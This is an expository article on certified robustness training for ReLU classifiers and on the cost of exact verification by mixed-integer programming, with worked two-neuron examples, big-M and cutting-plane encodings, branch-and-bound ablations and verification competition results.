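# Certified robustness training and the cost of exact neural network verification by mixed-integer programming

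## Robustness, exact verification and certified training: the basic ideas

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a region, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. It most often concerns robustness, meaning that a small change to an input leaves the network's answer unchanged. Verifiers are programs that take a trained network and search for a proof or a counterexample. Certified training changes how the network learns so that a proof is easier to find afterwards. Verifiers that are guaranteed to reach a verdict can take a very long time. One standard way to build them is mixed-integer programming (MIP), a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

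### Adversarial examples, the ε-ball and the margin

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that networks often make these mistakes with high confidence, and gave a quick way to produce such images. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but mislabels a second that looks identical to the human eye.

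The networks here are classifiers built from layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants (an affine function, $z = Wx + b$). In every layer but the last, each result then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(z, 0)$, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

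A proof needs an exact definition of "small change". The usual choice is the ε-ball around an input $x$, the set of all inputs $x'$ that differ from $x$ by at most ε in every coordinate. For a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to become brighter or darker independently by up to a tenth of the full range. This "ball" is actually a box. It is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges, but a few linear inequalities describe it completely.

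Write $f_i(x')$ for the score of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class. The margin against a wrong class $i$ is $m_i(x') = f_y(x') - f_i(x')$, and the input is robust if every margin stays positive over the whole ball. Verification then amounts to one minimisation:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{i \neq y} \; m_i(x')$$

A positive minimum means the input is robust. Otherwise the point that attains the minimum is a counterexample. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, so each image has nine margins to check. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem in this form and point out that only the sign of the minimum matters. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as it finds a lower bound above zero or a counterexample. The problem is still NP-hard, and every known method that always gives the right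 answer can take exponential time on some networks.

### Exact and incomplete verifiers

An exact verifier, often called "complete", proves robustness or finds a counterexample for every input, given enough time. An incomplete verifier works with a simplified version of the network, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) describe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* as an outer approximation. The approximation is a set that contains every output the network can reach over the ball, and usually some outputs it cannot. If the set contains no wrong answer, the input is robust. If it does contain one, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can really produce it, and the input remains undecided.

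The loss of precision can be large. Tjeng and colleagues computed the true distance to the nearest adversarial example for small digit classifiers and compared it with the distances that incomplete verifiers could guarantee. In the ε-ball setting, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, so a network robust at ε = 0.1 could be proved robust only up to about 0.05. These networks had not been trained with the incomplete verifiers in mind, and such training makes a large difference.

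By contrast, *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that constraint solvers that encode the network exactly take exponential time in the worst case, so newer verifiers use quickly computed, incomplete bounds inside an exact search. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach. It computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too weak. For smaller networks it also uses MIP.

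Exact verification is usually exact only for a network that computes with real numbers, while an actual network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for checking counterexamples for this reason, but concede that whether a counterexample extremely close to the boundary counts may still depend on numerical details.

### Three accuracies, and what a timeout does to one of them

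Papers on robustness report up to three figures for a classifier. Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly when nobody has perturbed them. Empirical accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the right answer over the whole ε-ball. The true robust share lies somewhere between the certified and the empirical figure, because a proof rules out every attack and a successful attack rules out any proof. (The names vary. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, write "natural" for standard and "adversarial" for empirical accuracy, whereas Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the true robust share itself.)

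Attacks can overstate robustness considerably. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an image of an eight on which a strong attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to fool the network at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect over a full test set. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.4, the attack gave an error of 39.22%, while the exact error was 48.98%.

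Certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, because undecided inputs do not count as certified. An exact verifier that runs out of time leaves an input undecided, just as an incomplete verifier can. Tjeng and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit classifier at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Their solver found counterexamples for 4.21% of the test images and proofs for 92.79%, and timed out on the remaining 3%, so the true error lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. Gowal and colleagues switched to a looser but faster method after ten minutes, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. This had little effect on a small network trained with a certified training method developed by others, where 3 of 10,000 images timed out at ε = 0.1 and 58 at ε = 0.3.

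The training method can make a large difference to certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a digit classifier adversarially at ε = 0.1 and obtained a standard accuracy of 99.47% and an empirical accuracy of 98.97%. Their verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they recorded the certified accuracy as approximately zero. With the same architecture and a certified training method, the certified accuracy was 98.26%. The first network may well be robust on most images, but the verifier could not prove it within the time limit. The zero is also a rough figure because the test stopped at ten images.

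Certified accuracy thus depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit. Time limits are often short. In the 2026 competition, the proposers of the benchmarks on larger image classifiers set a limit of 100 seconds per input, and a timeout earned no points. A network that is faster to verify will score higher under such a limit even if it is no more robust.

### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

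Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong or unsure. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins:

$$L(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

The loss falls whenever a margin grows. Mądry and colleagues proposed that robust training should minimise the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the ball, averaged over the training data:

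$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Computing the inner maximum is as hard as solving the verification problem, and training would require it for every example on every pass through the data, so practical methods use an estimate instead.

Adversarial training uses an attack, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the final point cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so adversarial training minimises a *lower* bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based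 attacks would do no better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The example of the eight that became a two shows that such an attack can miss a counterexample that is harder to find.

Certified training runs an incomplete verifier instead. The verifier supplies a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on each margin over the ball, and the training loss is $L(\underline{m})$. Because the loss falls as margins grow, margins that are too pessimistic give a loss that is too high, and the result is an *upper* bound:

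$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x') \;\le\; L(\underline{m})$$

Driving the left-hand side down guarantees nothing about the middle. Driving the right-hand side down does push the middle down, at the price of penalising the network for the verifier's imprecision as well as for its own mistakes. (Many recent methods use an approximation built from such an upper bound, without insisting that it remain one.)

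### Interval arithmetic, and stable and unstable ReLUs

The cheapest way to bound the margins is interval arithmetic. It keeps one lower and one upper bound for every neuron and pushes them through the network layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to an affine layer lie between $l$ and $u$. Split the weights into their positive part $W^+$ and their negative part $W^-$. The outputs then lie between

$$L = W^+ l + W^- u + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

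A positive weight maps the lower end of an input interval to the lower end of the output interval, and a negative weight swaps the two ends. Tsay (2026) gives the rule in this form in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form that tracks the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval, with $\mu' = W\mu + b$ and $r' = |W|r$. The second form shows that widths only add, so two sources of uncertainty never cancel in an affine layer. A ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval $[L, U]$ to $[\max(L,0), \max(U,0)]$.

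The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice on an ordinary input, so it is practical to use inside the training loop, where it is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

Interval arithmetic does not track how neurons depend on one another. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates this with a tiny network that adds $x$ to $-x$. The output is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. In a deep network, such errors feed into the next layer and grow.

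The same bounds sort the ReLUs into two groups. If $L \ge 0$, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged over the entire ball, and if $U \le 0$, it always returns zero. In both cases it is *stable*, and a verifier can replace it with a linear function. A ReLU whose input can take both signs is *unstable*. A solver has only computed bounds to work with, so it treats a ReLU as unstable whenever those bounds straddle zero. Loose bounds can therefore make it treat ReLUs that never switch as unstable. An exact verifier may have to consider two cases for each unstable ReLU, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$ combinations.

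### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows all of this at once. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both in $[-1, 1]$, which is the ε-ball around the point (0, 0) with ε = 1. Its two hidden neurons receive

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

the same first layer that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use in their worked example. There is one wrong class, and the margin against it is

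$$m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The affine rule gives $[-2, 2]$ for both $z_1$ and $z_2$. These bounds are exact. For example, $z_1$ equals 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (−1, −1). Both ReLUs are therefore unstable, and no tighter bounding method could make them stable. After the ReLUs, each interval is $[0, 2]$, and the last step gives $m \ge 2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. Because this bound is negative, interval arithmetic cannot rule out a wrong answer.

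An exact check goes through the four combinations of signs:

- With both ReLUs active, $x_2$ cancels and $m = 2.5 - 2x_1$, which is at least 0.5.
- With only the first active, $m = 2.5 - (x_1 + x_2)$, again at least 0.5.
- With only the second active, $m = 2.5 - (x_1 - x_2)$, and the bound is the same.
- With neither active, $m = 2.5$.

The true minimum is 0.5, which the network attains at (1, 0) among other points. So the input is robust, but intervals cannot prove it. As in Albarghouthi's example, the interval rules bound the margin as if $z_1$ and $z_2$ could both equal 2 at the same input, even though $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

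The true worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.47$. A weak attack that stopped at (0.5, 0) would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20, while the interval bound gives a loss of 1.70. Certified training with intervals would keep changing the network's weights until the bound improved, even though the network already classifies every point in the ball correctly.

It is harder to say how that pressure affects exact verification, and in particular whether training for a fast, loose proof also makes the exact proof faster. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network trained against one verification procedure becomes easy to verify by that procedure only. Yet on their own interval-trained networks they found that intervals alone could certify most of the images that a MIP solver could, and concluded that verification gets easier when training aims at it. However,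 they compared error rates, not how long the exact solver took on the images that intervals left undecided, which are the only ones that need it. Tsay notes that networks trained for certified robustness tend to have fewer unstable neurons, which should help a MIP solver, but also that certified training uses the bounds on hidden neurons only as a step towards a bound on the output. Any reduction in solver time would be a by-product.

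## How a mixed-integer solver verifies a network

Whether certified training shortens an exact proof depends on where the solver spends its time. A MIP solver accepts only linear constraints and integer requirements on some variables. The network's affine layers and the bounds of the ε-ball are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

### Encoding one ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $h = \max(z, 0)$, and suppose that $z$ stays between the computed bounds $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ over the whole ball. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable $a$, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and write

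$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a), \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le 0$, which together with $h \ge 0$ forces the output to zero. The first constraint then requires $z \le 0$, and the third becomes $0 \le z - l$, which always holds because $l$ is a valid lower bound. If $a = 1$, the third constraint becomes $h \le z$, which together with the first gives $h = z$. Then $h \ge 0$ requires $z \ge 0$, and $h \le u$ always holds. The constraints therefore allow exactly the input–output pairs that the ReLU can produce.

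The constants $l$ and $u$, called "big-M" constants, switch off whichever inequality belongs to the other case. Constants larger in magnitude would also give a correct encoding, but smaller ones could exclude inputs that the neuron receives, which would invalidate the proof.

Their size matters because the solver does not start with whole numbers. It starts with the LP relaxation, in which $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Raising $a$ lowers the limit $z - l(1-a)$ and raises the limit $ua$. The two meet at $a = (z-l)/(u-l)$, which is the most generous choice, so the relaxation allows

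$$\max(z, 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a plot of $h$ against $z$, this region is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, so it is called the "triangle relaxation". *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls it the Planet relaxation. It is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, so no other linear constraints on $z$ and $h$ alone could give a tighter relaxation.

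The triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows up to $-lu/(u-l)$. For a neuron with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 2$, that is about 0.095. Several earlier verifiers used a single constant $M = \max(-l, u)$ for both bounds. For the same neuron, $M$ would be 2 and the relaxation would allow an output of up to 1 at $z = 0$, an error about ten times as large.

### Bounds before search

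The MIP for a whole network minimises the margin subject to the ε-ball, one equation for each affine step, and the constraints above for each unstable ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues instead ask whether any allowed image gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. This requires a further 0-or-1 variable for each class that could have the highest score. If the constraints have no solution, the image is robust.

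None of this can start without values for $l$ and $u$, and there is a trade-off in computing them. Interval arithmetic is fast but loose. A linear program is slower but tighter. It maximises or minimises a neuron's input subject to the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues combine the two in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening:

1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the ReLU is always inactive, and work on this neuron stops.
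2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is zero or more, the ReLU is always active, and work stops.
3. Only if the interval still straddles zero, repeat both steps with linear programs.

Stopping early loses nothing, because the encoding of a stable ReLU ($h = z$ or $h = 0$) does not contain $l$ or $u$. The procedure also never runs linear programs on the first layer, because pixels vary independently within the ball and interval arithmetic is already exact there.

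Each stable ReLU needs no 0-or-1 variable, which eliminates most of these variables in favourable cases. Tjeng and colleagues tested several networks, including a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with a certified method. At ε = 0.1, an average of only 121 of its ReLUs per image remained possibly unstable.

Similarly, the solver can drop a class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, because the dropped class cannot have the top score anywhere in the ball. For the same network, this eliminated an average of 6.57 of the ten classes.

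### Branch and bound on the two-neuron network

The solver handles what remains by branch and bound. It first solves the LP relaxation of the full problem, which gives a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, the proof is complete. If every $a$ in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution corresponds to an actual computation of the network, and the bound is exact. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU whose $a$ is fractional and creates two subproblems, one with $a = 0$ and one with $a = 1$. Each subproblem, or node, has its own relaxation with one fewer triangle. The solver discards a node if its bound is good enough and splits it otherwise.

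The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the whole process. Its margin is $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, where $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[-2, 2]$, so $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, and the upper edge of each triangle gives the constraint $h \le z/2 + 1$.

At the root, adding the two upper edges gives $h_1 + h_2 \le (z_1 + z_2)/2 + 2 = x_1 + 2$. This is at most 3, so $m \ge -0.5$. The bound is tighter than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic because the linear program constrains both neurons to depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it is still negative. The relaxation attains it, for example, at $(1, 0)$, where it sets both outputs to 1.5 with $a_1 = a_2 = 0.75$. In the real network both outputs are 1 there, which gives the true minimum of 0.5.

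Now split on the first neuron. If $z_1 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$, and since $h_2$ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5. This branch needs no further work. If $z_1 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = z_1$, and

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; z_1 + \frac{z_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1.$$

At $(1, 1)$ the right-hand side is 3, so the bound is still −0.5. The split does not improve the bound on this side because all the error now comes from the second neuron, where $z_2 = 0$ and the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows 1. Recomputing the bounds on $z_2$ would not help either, since $z_2$ can still reach both −2 and 2 when $z_1 \ge 0$.

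The solver therefore splits on $z_2$. The margin is $2.5 - z_1$ when $z_2 \le 0$ and $2.5 - 2x_1$ when $z_2 \ge 0$, and it is at least $0.5$ in both cases.

| Node | Added constraints | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.5 | split on $z_1$ |
| 2 | $z_1 \le 0$ | 0.5 | close |
| 3 | $z_1 \ge 0$ | −0.5 | split on $z_2$ |
| 4 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 | close |
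| 5 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | 0.5 | close |

The search proves that the minimum is exactly 0.5 after visiting five of the seven nodes in a full tree over two ReLUs. It skips two because it settles two sign patterns at once at node 2. A verifier that needs only the sign of the margin would visit the same five nodes. If the constant in the margin were 3.1 instead of 2.5, the root bound would be 0.1 and that verifier would stop at the first node.

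### What each preparation step saves

Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of these steps by removing them one at a time. They verified the certified digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1 on a machine with eight processors. In the table, "bounds" is the mean time per image spent computing $l$ and $u$, and "search" is the time spent in branch and bound.

| Step removed | Bounds (s) | Search (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
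|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the verifier ran linear programs on every neuron straight away. This doubled the time but left the number of nodes unchanged, as expected, since progressive tightening only avoids unnecessary work.

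"Restricted input domain" means computing the bounds over the ε-ball of the image in question. The alternative is to compute them once over all possible images and reuse them. This avoids recomputing the bounds for each image, but they are very loose for any particular one, and the mean number of nodes rose from about 2 to about 650. The 57.96 seconds per image with reuse excludes 3,593 seconds of one-off preparation.

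Without asymmetric bounds, the verifier used a single $M$ for both sides of each ReLU and took 4,598 seconds in total. It spent 97% of that time computing bounds, probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the relaxed ReLUs of earlier ones, so looser triangle relaxations make each round of bounds worse and leave more neurons for the next round. The search took 133 seconds, which is still over a thousand times longer than with all the steps in place.

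With every step in place, the search accounts for only about 2% of the total time, and the median number of nodes is zero. Almost all of the "exact verification time" for this network is therefore spent computing bounds. A training method could change either the search time or the bound computation time, and the total alone may not show which. The ablation covers only one certified network, and the split would probably be different for an adversarially trained network with many more unstable ReLUs.

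### Tighter constraints for a whole neuron

The triangle is the best possible relaxation of a ReLU given only the range of $z$. But $z$ is a weighted sum of inputs that have their own ranges, and the big-M encoding does not use this fact. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how loose the resulting relaxation can be, using a neuron that sums $n$ inputs, each between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. When the inputs alternate between $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, the sum and the true output are both 0, and the tightest convex relaxation also gives exactly 0. The big-M relaxation allows an output of $\gamma n/2$, which is 50 for $\gamma = 1$ and 100 inputs.

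One known way to tighten the relaxation is to give each neuron its own copy of all its inputs. This makes the relaxation as tight as it can be for a single neuron, but it adds many variables. A layer of 500 neurons that takes a 784-pixel digit image as input would need 393,284 continuous variables instead of 1,284.

Anderson and colleagues obtain the same tightness without extra variables, by using more inequalities. Consider a neuron $h = \max(w \cdot x + b,\, 0)$ with inputs $L_i \le x_i \le U_i$, and assume for simplicity that all its weights are positive. (For a negative weight, swap $L_i$ and $U_i$.) For every subset $I$ of the inputs,

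$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i\big(x_i - L_i(1-a)\big) \;+\; \Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i U_i\Big)\,a.$$

This constraint never excludes a real output. With $a = 1$, the right-hand side is $w \cdot x + b$ with some inputs replaced by their upper limits, so it is at least $h$. With $a = 0$, it is a sum of nonnegative terms $w_i(x_i - L_i)$. If $I$ contains every input, the formula becomes the big-M constraint $h \le z - l(1-a)$, and if $I$ is empty, it becomes $h \le ua$, so only the other subsets give new constraints.

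A neuron with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ of these inequalities, too many to write down. The solver instead solves the relaxation with the big-M constraints, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again. Finding that inequality takes time linear in $n$, because each input contributes either $w_i(x_i - L_i(1-a))$ or $w_i U_i a$, and the solver takes the smaller of the two.

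In the two-neuron network, the subset containing only $x_2$ gives $h_1 \le x_2 + 1$ for the first neuron and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ for the second. Their sum is $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, so adding these two inequalities lets the solver prove at the root, without branching, that the margin is at least 0.5.

The formulation is the tightest possible for each neuron taken separately, but Anderson and colleagues point out that combining these formulations does not necessarily give the tightest one for the whole network. Adding a few rounds of inequalities still improved the solve times of Gurobi, a widely used commercial MIP solver, by orders of magnitude on digit classifiers.

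### NP-completeness and the individual network

No formulation removes the worst case. Zhang and colleagues note that deciding whether the ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The encoding above shows that the problem is in NP, because given the right value of every $a$, a single linear program can confirm the counterexample in polynomial time.

Verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. One such translation represents each logical variable as an input between 0 and 1. The condition "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$, which outputs 1 if the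 condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out in-between values such as 0.5, the network also computes $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each input, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all of these expressions zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

This describes the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and doesn't determine how hard it is to verify a given network at a given ε. If all the ReLUs are stable, verification takes one linear program, and only unstable ReLUs add cases. The digit classifier in the ablation had 121 unstable ReLUs on an average image, yet most images needed no branching at all. Even the networks built from 3-SAT formulas were manageable at the size used in the competition, where the formulas had up to 100 variables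 and four of the tools solved all 100 instances.

The theorem also leaves open whether training can make verification easy, so this has to be measured.

### The same search on graphics processors

Most current verifiers keep branch and bound but replace the linear programs (LPs) with bound propagation. A general LP solver runs on ordinary processors and becomes slow on large networks. Bound propagation gives a similar bound with a single backward pass through the network, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do this for many branches at once.

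The pass starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. This line is the upper edge of the triangle if the ReLU's output has a negative coefficient, and the lower bound $h \ge \alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, if the coefficient is positive. Repeating this layer by layer gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ε-ball has a simple formula.

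In the two-neuron network both coefficients are negative, and the pass gives

$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - \Big(\frac{z_1}{2} + 1\Big) - \Big(\frac{z_2}{2} + 1\Big) \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5,$$

the same as the linear program at the root. In deeper networks the result is often weaker, but it can never be wrong, because every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound. A method called α-CROWN adjusts the values of $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible.

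After a split, a branch may require $z_1 \ge 0$, but the final step still minimises over the entire ball, including the part where $z_1$ is negative. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the split may then fail to tighten the bound. β-CROWN solves this by subtracting $\beta z_1$ from the function to be minimised, where $\beta \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. This can only lower the function on the branch, so the bound remains valid, but it raises the function wherever $z_1$ is negative. For example, suppose the function is $x_1$, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and the branch requires $x_1 \ge 0$. The bound is −1 without the multiplier and 0 with $\beta = 1$, which is the true minimum on the branch. β-CROWN tunes $\beta$ together with $\alpha$.

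Zhang and colleagues put the resulting speed-up over an off-the-shelf solver at two to three orders of magnitude, especially on large networks. But they also found hard instances on which the leading specialised verifiers ran out of time while a general MIP solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. They attribute the difference to cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. (Anderson's inequalities are an example.) MIP solvers routinely generate cutting planes, and a single one may involve the variables $a$ and neurons from several layers. Earlier bound propagation methods could not handle such general constraints.

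The GCP-CROWN method of Zhang and colleagues combines the two approaches. A MIP solver runs on the CPU with branching switched off and only produces cutting planes, while the GPU explores branches using a version of bound propagation that accepts arbitrary linear constraints. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, and it took under five seconds per instance on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition.

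MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier for GPUs, takes an intermediate approach, using constraints that link small groups of neurons. Zhang and colleagues regard such multi-neuron constraints as a limited form of cutting plane.

### Where general MIP solvers still serve

The field has moved towards these specialised tools, as results from the annual competitions show. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which includes β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, won the main track in 2025 with 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points. According to Ladner and colleagues, it won again in 2026 with 2,344.0 out of 2,400 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. None of the thirteen tools in 2026 relied on a general MIP solver alone.

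Several verification tools use a MIP solver as a component. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN has a MIP mode that uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, with bounds from α-CROWN in place of the slow linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested adding a method of intermediate speed and tightness. Bright, a newer tool from the University of Kent, can pass individual branches to a MIP solver under certain conditions. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, also includes MIP solving. The competition reports show that MIP is still useful but not how much it contributes, because they do not give the number of instances each tool settled with it.

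On its own, a general solver now performs poorly compared with specialised tools. *FocusBranch* (2026) tested Gurobi on a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. Gurobi verified no convolutional instances with three to six changed pixels. On fully connected networks it verified some, but fewer than the specialised tool and more slowly on average. This result does not transfer directly to the ε-ball, because when any pixel may take any value, the bounds on each neuron are wide from the start, and a big-M encoding is weakest when bounds are wide.

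Certified networks are difficult even for the specialised tools. The 2026 competition included 60 instances from six image classifiers trained with a recent certified method. The benchmark's proposer chose the instances to cover a wide range of running times under α,β-CROWN, including 18 that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 robust and found counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines an attack with bound propagation but never branches, also found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the instances robust. Every proof on this benchmark therefore came from tools that do more than a single round of bounding.

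Recent papers on certified training mostly time GPU verifiers, so their figures are only a limited guide to how long a MIP solver would take. Stable ReLUs reduce the number of cases either tool has to search, and loose bounds slow both. But a MIP solver spends far longer on each node and often gets a stronger bound, whereas a GPU verifier processes many nodes with weaker bounds. Which of two networks is faster to verify could therefore depend on the verifier. Zhang and colleagues found hard instances on which the general solver was faster, so the two types of tool are not always slow on the same problems.

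## What makes one network costlier to verify than another

A network's size is a poor predictor of how long exact verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues verified two digit classifiers with identical layers at ε = 0.1. Their solver averaged 3.52 seconds per image on the network trained for certified robustness and 135.74 seconds on the adversarially trained one. The difference must therefore come from the trained weights.

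Total verification time is roughly the time to compute bounds plus the number of search nodes times the time per node. Unstable ReLUs, wide bounds, a large relaxation gap and a small true margin all tend to add nodes. Each wrong class that the bounds cannot rule out needs a separate proof. Dense weights mainly increase the time per node, because they give every linear program more nonzero coefficients. In trained networks these properties often rise and fall together, so it is rarely possible to identify the cause of a slow verification from timings alone.

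### Unstable ReLUs

A verifier that splits on ReLUs may, in the worst case, need $2^U$ times as much computation as a single bound requires, where $U$ is the number of unstable ReLUs (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so one more unstable ReLU can double the work.

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, tested the effect of instability without changing what the network computes. Their tool, ReluSplitter, replaces a stable neuron with a small group of neurons that gives the same output. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between 3 and 7, so the ReLU simply returns $z$. For every $z$,

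$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 4.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4.5 - z) + 4.5 = z,$$

but both ReLUs on the left are unstable, with inputs in $[-1.5, 2.5]$ and $[-2.5, 1.5]$. In Li and Nguyen's example network, this one replacement raises the number of possible sign combinations from 4 to 16. On a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers, such replacements slowed verification by a factor of more than five on average. On convolutional and residual networks, some instances that had taken under 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200.

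The replacement slows exact search by adding cases, adding a layer and widening the relaxation gap. At $z = 4.5$, the triangle relaxation lets the first ReLU return about 0.94 while the second returns 0, so the relaxed neuron can output 5.44 instead of 4.5. Interval arithmetic still puts the neuron's output in $[3, 7]$, so an interval proof is no harder or easier than before.

### How interval widths compound

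Widths follow a simple recursion. Doubling the half-widths in the interval rule $r' = |W|r$ gives, for a single neuron $i$,

$$D_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\, d_j,$$

where $D_i$ is the width of the neuron's input interval and $d_j$ is the width of output $j$ of the previous layer. In words, a neuron's width is the sum of its absolute weights times the widths of the outputs it receives. The biases do not appear in it, so they move an interval without widening it.

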